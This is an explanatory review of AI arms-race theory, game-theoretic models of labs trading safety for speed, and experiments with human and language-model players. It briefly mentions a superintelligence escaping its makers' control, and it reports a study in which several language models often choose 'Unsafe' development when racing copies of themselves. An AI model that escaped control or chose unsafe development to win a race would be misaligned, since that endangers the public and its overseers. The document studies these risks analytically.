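Other governments cannot see a state's motives, so they look at the weapons it buys, how much it reveals about those weapons and how large its forces are. Jervis stressed the type of weapon, but this is a less useful clue when a state has promised to protect an overseas ally, because the ships and troops it needs could also carry out an invasion. Missile defence, by contrast, looks harmless but can make a first strike more tempting. A state that could destroy most of its enemy's missiles and shoot down the rest would have less to fear from starting a nuclear war.

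Openness is a better sign, since a government that publishes its plans and admits inspectors will find it harder to prepare a surprise attack. In Fearon's earlier model, openness also reduces the amount both sides need to build. But a peaceful state that is weak may want to hide how few weapons it has or where it keeps them, and an aggressor may parade its weapons to frighten its neighbours into concessions.

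The size of a state's forces can be a misleading sign of its intentions. When the race between a greedy and a peaceful state in Fearon's model ends without war, the peaceful state has at least as many arms as its rival, because it has to deter an attack and the greedy state has no attack to fear. Outsiders tend to suspect the side with more weapons, so they may suspect the wrong state. A country with two hostile neighbours may likewise need more weapons than either of them, and each neighbour may take this as evidence that the country plans to attack. Fearon adds that some aggressive rulers build large armies because militarism helps them at home, so a large force does not prove that a state is peaceful either.

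A state can show it is peaceful by holding back while its rival arms, because an aggressor that held back would give up a chance to conquer. Weak states and states that would suffer most from an arms race or a war are especially likely to do this. But a state may also hold back because it has run out of money. Refusing an arms treaty is just as hard to interpret, since a peaceful government might refuse a limit that would leave it open to attack.

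### The case for staying ahead in AI

Applied to AI, the argument for defence is that a responsible country or company should build the most powerful systems first, because otherwise a less responsible one will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought it could give up some of its lead to make its AI safe, and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable.

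The argument works best if the leader's efforts do not speed up its rival. A country with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on testing and still be six months ahead. But if its efforts provoke the rival into narrowing the gap to four months, it can no longer spend six months on testing without falling behind. The lead also doesn't improve safety if the government refuses to give up any of it.

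The US government aims to lead in AI. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promises to pursue "global AI dominance" and remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported that he said the United States would not put brakes on AI. He compared warnings about its dangers to other "hoaxes" and explained why he would not cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

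Three days later, Trump said that working with President Xi Jinping on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, which reported the remark, also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that if Congress over-regulated AI, "we'll lose the race to China".

American policy has been more mixed than these remarks suggest. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review before release. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump also announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns signed by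 the leaders of six large American technology companies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A leader can easily endorse human control in a speech, so Xi's remark alone is little evidence of whether China would accept limits.

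### The case against racing to lead

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also show why it would be dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to overwhelm a rival state might also escape its makers' control. If it did not, the small group controlling it would have enough power to threaten democracy in their own country.

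This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the winner to dominate the world, but a weaker one to someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited advantage, such as faster economic growth and better conventional weapons. Such an advantage might be worth having, yet too small for a rival to start a nuclear war to prevent it. Johnson's concern about losing to China does not depend on superintelligence. However, a smaller advantage justifies less risk, so a government with this limited goal has little reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of its AI.

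Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a country's own interest, which amounts to calling it suboptimal in Glaser's sense. In their view, racing would increase the danger of nuclear conflict and leave less time for safety research, and the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, for instance because spies could steal its methods and erase its lead. They think international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much lower risk.

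The same two researchers wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent. The later one examines Aschenbrenner's plan more closely. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume the United States could build superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that treats safety as an important goal, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly also would not prevent dictatorship if a future leader used the technology against the country's own people.

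They concede that China might not start a war over AI. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They are more worried about a crisis in which one side could see the other's AI improving rapidly. A confrontation over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

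Outsiders also struggle to judge the AI rivalry by the signs they use for weapons, because AI has many civilian uses and is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues note that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This suggests that it has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race, whatever its officials say.

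The critics' preferred alternative also has problems. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the less cautious developer might build superintelligence first. A common rule would avoid this, but it would need inspections that both countries would accept. Even then, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit on computing power might only delay it. Defenders of racing can fairly ask what happens after the delay. But Aschenbrenner wants a lead for the same reason, to gain time, and a limit that held would provide that time without provoking China to hurry.

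Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under human control with a rival, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This does not depend on an agreement or inspections. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leading country could share AI control methods without slowing its own work, but they might still help the rival catch up, because a military can make more use of an AI system that reliably follows orders.

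## Models of races to build a risky technology

Methods for keeping AI under control help only if developers take the time to use them, and a developer that fears losing the race may not. Researchers study this problem with models in which competitors gain speed by spending less time, money or computing power on testing their systems and making them safe. In these models, the winner's system may then cause a disaster that also hurts the losers.

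### The race to the precipice

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published as a journal article in 2016. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

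A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level of 0.49, which gives it a score of 0.11 and a 49 percent chance of success. B prefers this to losing, which would be worth nothing to it. A therefore has to cut its safety level, B cuts further, and so on until B takes no precautions. B's score is then 0.6, and A wins with a safety level just under 0.3, which means about a 70 percent chance of disaster. If both teams had taken full precautions, A would still have won, without that risk.

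Lower enmity makes the same race safer. If e is 0.5, B gets half the value of a success when A wins, so B undercuts A only if its own chance of success would be more than half of A's. A can keep a safety level of 0.6, because B would have to cut its own level below 0.3 to win. The chance of disaster then falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, A can take full precautions. In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

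To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set each team's capability anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, and the race is safer. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
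| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about its own position or its rivals' must choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to accept more danger. This result depends on each team choosing only once, so that nobody can use the information to check whether a rival is showing restraint.

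Governments and companies can do little about how much skill matters, but they can reduce enmity by merging projects, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a pledge by every firm to give away part of its profits if it wins. If both teams in the example above with enmity 1 pledged half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own victory, the effect would be the same as halving the enmity, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 percent. Such pledges are hard to trust, because the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to enforce them.

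### Whether careful behaviour spreads

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams work out their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead copy whoever is doing well. One example is a short race in which the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each per year of the race. Two careless developers finish sooner, so they get 75 each per year. If a careless developer races a careful one, the careless one gets 150 per year and the careful one gets nothing.

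A disaster wipes out a careless developer's gains. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a careless developer gains an average of 75 against a careful rival and 37.5 against a careless one, while a careful developer gains 50 and 0. Each developer does better by being careless whatever the rival does, yet both would gain more if both were careful than if both were careless, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. If the chance of disaster is 80 percent, the careless developer's averages fall to 30 and 15. Care is then the best response to a careful rival, and carelessness is still the best response to a careless one, as in the Stag Hunt. Han and colleagues found that care tends to spread in this case when developers copy one another.

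At this speed, the dilemma exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers do better if they all skip precautions, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce total welfare. Their total includes only the developers' welfare, so a rule might still be worth having to protect everyone else. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the careless developer, but the results were the same when its rivals shared the loss.

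### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that the threat of even a huge disaster need not make firms slow down. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

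Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reduces this reasoning to a comparison between deploying AGI first and letting a rival do so. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that harms both sides equally.

| Each side's loss in a disaster | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the rival deploys first | Advantage of being first |
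|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 − 500 − 10 = −460 | −500 | 40 |

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both results, so it doesn't affect which one a player prefers. If the disaster were five times worse, the advantage of being first would still be 40. With a loss of 200, a player would rather be first whenever AGI is worth more than 20, but would expect to gain from deploying it only if it were worth more than 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range by raising only its upper limit. For the same reason, Tan expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself.

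The result holds only if the winner takes nearly everything. If the two sides split the 100 equally, neither would give up the 10 to be first. A disaster must also harm both sides equally and be equally likely whoever deploys. If a player thinks its rival's system has only a 40 percent chance of working, a larger possible loss increases the advantage of being first, from 60 when the loss is 200 to 140 when it is 1,000. This is a numerical version of Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead, and two rivals can each believe it about the other.

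The size of the disaster is irrelevant only if waiting also does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys a year later with a system that has a 60 percent chance of working. If failure causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 400 from holding back and 460 from deploying, so holding back is better.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than any outcome in the table. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. In their model, two players can both settle on caution when the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND players decide before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and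 assume that the other will rush. Players who could still change each other's minds would be closer to the situation in RAND's model.

### How much faster competing labs might go

These models show that a race can be too fast, but they don't measure how much too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this for three frontier AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stood to gain.

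Slower development has two opposite effects on the danger. The labs spend more months with hazardous systems, but they know more about safety by the time they reach each new level of capability. Gan assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been, which makes delay worthwhile in the cases compared here:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
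|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the single share that would maximize the labs' joint profit, so it does not account for harm to anyone else. Even a share of 0.06 percent is more computing power than each lab started with, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and so grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months.

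Racing labs go so fast partly because they are competing for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, instead of one in three. A lab that delays by a month on its own loses about 2.75 percent of its expected profit, 2.5 percent because its odds are worse and 0.25 percent because the money comes later.

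Each lab also ignores most of the danger it causes. When one lab delays, all three become safer, but that lab counts only its own third of the benefit. For the delay to be worth 2.75 percent to that lab, it must be worth 8.25 percent to the three together. Under a common rule, the labs would count the whole benefit and none would lose ground to a rival, so a month's delay would need to be worth only 0.25 percent.

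The labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability when they compete and each counts only a third of the danger from its own research. Without the contest, they would spend 0.33 percent. If they still competed but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1 percent. The two causes have a much larger effect together because a lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every advantage of speed.

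This is also why restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab adopted the rule's 0.06 percent by itself, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. In Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's business, and by speeding up if it is small.

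Gan also predicts that safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, will not slow the race. Suppose audits made every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That reduction is substantial, and slightly larger than the one from a single lab's restraint, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not. With the same safety share, a common rule would reduce the chance to 4.1 percent.

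Open publication could replace a speed limit in theory. If every lab published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger to itself as much as to the others. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace a common speed limit would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

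The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that share. The model's result is therefore the comparison with a common rule, since the speed of the race was assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less of the difference. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest would make labs choose the assumed speed, because they would go faster even without a contest.

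Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress. Otherwise, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI. A domestic rule also would not bind foreign labs.

### When danger stops the race

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it, so no lab can slow down in response to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In this model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge.

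Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by about 10 percent a year, and if both keep pace with safety, by about 5 percent. What they do depends on the yearly risk of disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety:

- Below 5 percent, the extra growth is worth the risk, and no arrangement to keep pace with safety lasts.
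- Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms prefer the slower pace and will keep to it if each expects the other to do so. But a race can also continue, because a firm that slows to half speed against a rival that never slows gives up about 10 percent of growth a year.
- Above 10 percent, permanent racing cannot last, since a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

Danger deters these firms because the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, whereas in Tan's comparison the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. These firms care only about their own profits, and they would slow down at lower levels of risk if they also cared about harm to others.

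As with weapons, secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race for months before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, a long enough gap between building a model and releasing it can make mutual restraint impossible, which is a reason to let outside evaluators see internal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams were safer when they knew less, but they could not respond to what they learned, whereas these firms can watch each other and punish a rival's cheating by racing too.

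*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and for good. If the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, and each firm knows the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, both stop at a predictable level of technology. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. This is certain in a version where both would prefer to stop at once but each thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop.

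Faster news is not always better, though. When trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Some company leaders describe their own position in these terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies' situation is closer to a Stag Hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. However, such statements don't commit the companies to anything, and experiments with people playing these games are a better test of how competitors behave.

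### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also reward safety if customers suffer from unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other firms, which bear the costs of the system's mistakes. Those firms will pay more for a safer system, which gives the company a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the firms generally increases that investment. For example, if a customer-service system's errors cost a retailer $100,000 a year and better testing would halve them, the retailer would pay up to $50,000 a year more for the tested system.

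This mechanism works for harm that falls on the buyer. A retailer would not pay $50,000 to avert harm to strangers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI do fall on third parties. The model also deals with errors of limited impact, assumes that the competing firms are alike, and describes competition among firms that use AI, not among the labs that build it. The report adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Markets may therefore make everyday AI more reliable while still rewarding labs for risking catastrophe.

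## Experiments with competing players and a survey of experts

The models of arms races assume that competitors either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. Real people may be more trusting or more frightened than that. Economists test this with games in which volunteers' choices affect how much they are paid.

### Buying rockets out of fear

For *Arms Races and Conflict*, a 2019 working paper published in a journal in 2021, Abbink, Dong and Huang had 228 students at Monash University in Australia play a game of arming and attacking in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike.

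If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all earlier lottery winnings and nine-tenths of any later ones. A player who struck with fewer rockets suffered the same losses and did the rival no harm. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. The attacker never gained money from a strike.

Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never strike or buy a rocket. A strike in the last round costs AU$1.50 and earns nothing, so nobody would make one. A rocket bought in round 12 would then be useless, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. In fact, many students bought rockets and many struck:

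| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Rockets are visible and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Same head start, but the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

The first version supports deterrence. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither was ever ahead, and nobody struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the 13 strikes came as soon as a player was one rocket ahead.

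The experiment also supports the objection that arms races waste money. Each of the 12 evenly matched pairs spent AU$24 on rockets, the most the rules allowed. Two players with no rockets were also evenly matched, so a strike would also have ruined both, and they could have had the same peace without spending anything. But a player who skipped a round while the rival bought a rocket fell behind, and could catch up only if the rival later skipped a round too. The game is closer to the Stag Hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player could profit from being the only one armed.

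Of the players who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82 percent said they wanted insurance against a strike, and fewer than 5 percent said they had wanted to strike. Yet when rockets were visible, most of the pairs in which one player got ahead ended in a strike. A player therefore had good reason to worry when a rival bought rockets, even for protection, which is the security dilemma on a small scale.

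Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but saved no money. One player got ahead in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, and none of those pairs ended in a strike, presumably because the player who was ahead could not be sure of it. This seems to count against openness, which helps rivals reach a safe level of arms in Fearon's model, but the students had no agreement to monitor and knew nothing about each other's stocks. Real governments have partial and sometimes mistaken intelligence, which can convince them that they are ahead.

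When one player began half a rocket ahead, nine of the favoured players struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the player who started behind overtook the leader and struck. The rise in strikes from 45 to 70 percent is only just statistically significant. Peace was also possible without equality. In seven of the nine pairs that avoided a strike, one player kept a lead of at least one and a half rockets. Most strikes came when the gap was half a rocket, a lead that the other player could reverse with a single purchase.

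This version was the most violent, but players also spent the least in it, partly because strikes often ended the buying early. Judged by spending alone, it would have looked like the safest version.

To add trade, Abbink and colleagues gave each pair 60 seconds per round to divide AU$7. If the two demands added up to no more than that, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, each kept only the lottery winnings. In the pairs that stayed at peace, almost every negotiation succeeded, usually with an equal split. A strike ended the trading, so the attacker gave up future income as well as the AU$1.50. Strikes became much rarer, but spending on rockets did not fall. Trade gave players a reason not to attack, but they still wanted insurance. Trade does not guarantee peace outside the laboratory, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914.

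The experiment cannot show that arming itself caused the strikes, because it had no version in which players could strike but not buy rockets. Abbink and Thomas de Haan had run something close to that in 2014, a game in which nobody bought weapons and whoever struck first was safe from the other player. Under some conditions, up to 80 percent of players struck. Fear can therefore lead to attacks without an arms race if the first to strike is safe. In the rocket game, buying rockets created that advantage when one player got ahead and removed it when both kept pace.

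### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

The students in the rocket game might have struck because they feared an attack. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) separately tested the fear of falling behind, which is the motive for preventive war, using a game in which only the declining player could start a fight.

The game has two stages, each with a sum of money to divide. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs both players money, and the winner takes the sums from both stages. Suppose each sum is 100, a fight costs each player 30, and the declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning now but a much smaller chance later. Fighting now is worth an average of 0.8 × 200 − 30 = 130 to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 100 in the first stage and has no reason to keep a promise about the second,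 so a declining player who cares only about money fights. If the chance of winning now were 60 percent, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 200 − 30 = 90, and an offer of 90 would be enough to prevent a fight.

Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding promise, as Fearon's theory of the commitment problem implies. But the differences were much smaller than the theory predicts, and players did not divide neatly into those who always fought and those who never did. Letting players exchange messages or pairing them repeatedly with the same partner also made fights rarer. Generous first offers helped most when fighting was very expensive, and fights almost disappeared when the rising player then offered as much as possible. In the laboratory, a shift in power made war more likely but not inevitable.

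### A race between two imaginary companies

Neither of these games involves a choice between speed and safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested the kind of race that Han had earlier studied in theory. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 172 pairs. Each player played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

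In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a company by one step and an Unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more in that round: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

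The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble to influence how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under either maximum, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict what they did in the race. In a version added later with a maximum of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which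 suggests that they did respond to the risk, but only weakly.

The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few players. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 units, but has a 10 percent chance of losing them all to a setback, so the average payoff is about 99. Choosing Unsafe every time would average only about 12. The best reply to a careful rival was therefore to be slightly less careful, much as teams undercut each other in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

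After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe right after their rival did. In one of their simpler analyses, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time. People whose first move was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

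The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and narrowly. Simpler analyses, which assumed that being behind had the same effect whatever the players had just done, found a slight effect in the opposite direction, though chance could explain it.

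The researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results. They also did not control what each player's rival did. For instance, a player's early recklessness may have provoked the rival, making the rival's next move partly a result of the player's own habits.

More importantly, the experiment cannot measure how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every player had a rival. Unsafe moves earned more in each round whatever the other player did, so some people might have chosen them just as often if they had been developing the technology alone. In addition, a setback affected only the winner, and people might take more care if an accident would also hurt their rival or the public.

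### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17 percent of its moves, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. Most models varied much less in their behaviour than people did.

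These figures are weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if a company put it in charge of a real project. Telling a model to act as a more cautious or more daring executive changed its share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The instruction could matter more than anything in the race itself. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, but this pattern reversed when its instructions described a more daring executive. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same whatever its position.

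It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its play also changed when the researchers replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q, although the game was identical, and it depended on which letter stood for which move. A larger model might do much better, but sensible-looking moves are not enough to show that a model has followed the race.

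### From players to governments and companies

The human players had little at stake. Students in the rocket game earned an average of AU$31.50 for about an hour, and the prize in the AI race was £2. With so little to lose, people can strike out of spite or curiosity and soon forget about it. Three students struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear. A government considering a nuclear attack faces the deaths of its own citizens, which should make it more cautious, but it also has far more to lose by waiting too long. Experiments with such small payments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

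The players were also unlike the people who make such decisions. The rocket game used undergraduates, and the AI race used online volunteers, 44 percent of them South African and 11 percent Polish, with no known experience of running an AI company. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might reason their way to a peace without arms, although slight doubt about the other side's reasoning could undo it. The experiments also leave out the pressures inside a state that Glaser blames for suboptimal arming, because each side was a single person.

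Wording may also have affected how people played. The instructions for the rocket game used the words "tokens" and "deactivating" the other person, which avoided prompting the students to act like generals but also removed the horror of killing. In the AI race, players saw the words "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which might have made some of them more careful and led others to treat recklessness as part of the role. Neither game was tested with different wording, so the size of any effect is unknown.

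Players in both games also had fewer ways to avoid an arms race than real rivals do. They could not talk, negotiate a limit or punish cheating except through moves in the game, and nobody could scrap a rocket. The rocket game shows that fear alone can make people arm and attack when they have nothing to gain. But the 45 percent strike rate among students cannot be used to estimate how often governments do so or how likely war is.

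### What experts expect from competition in AI

Experts can take real companies and governments into account, but they must rely on judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds and covered 24 risks.

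For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. "Severe" harm, the fourth level, meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm, the fifth, meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

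Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, at an average of 3.49 out of 5. This tied for the highest rating with dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6 percent, compared with 21 to 22 percent for each of the other two risks. A large enough financial loss would count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

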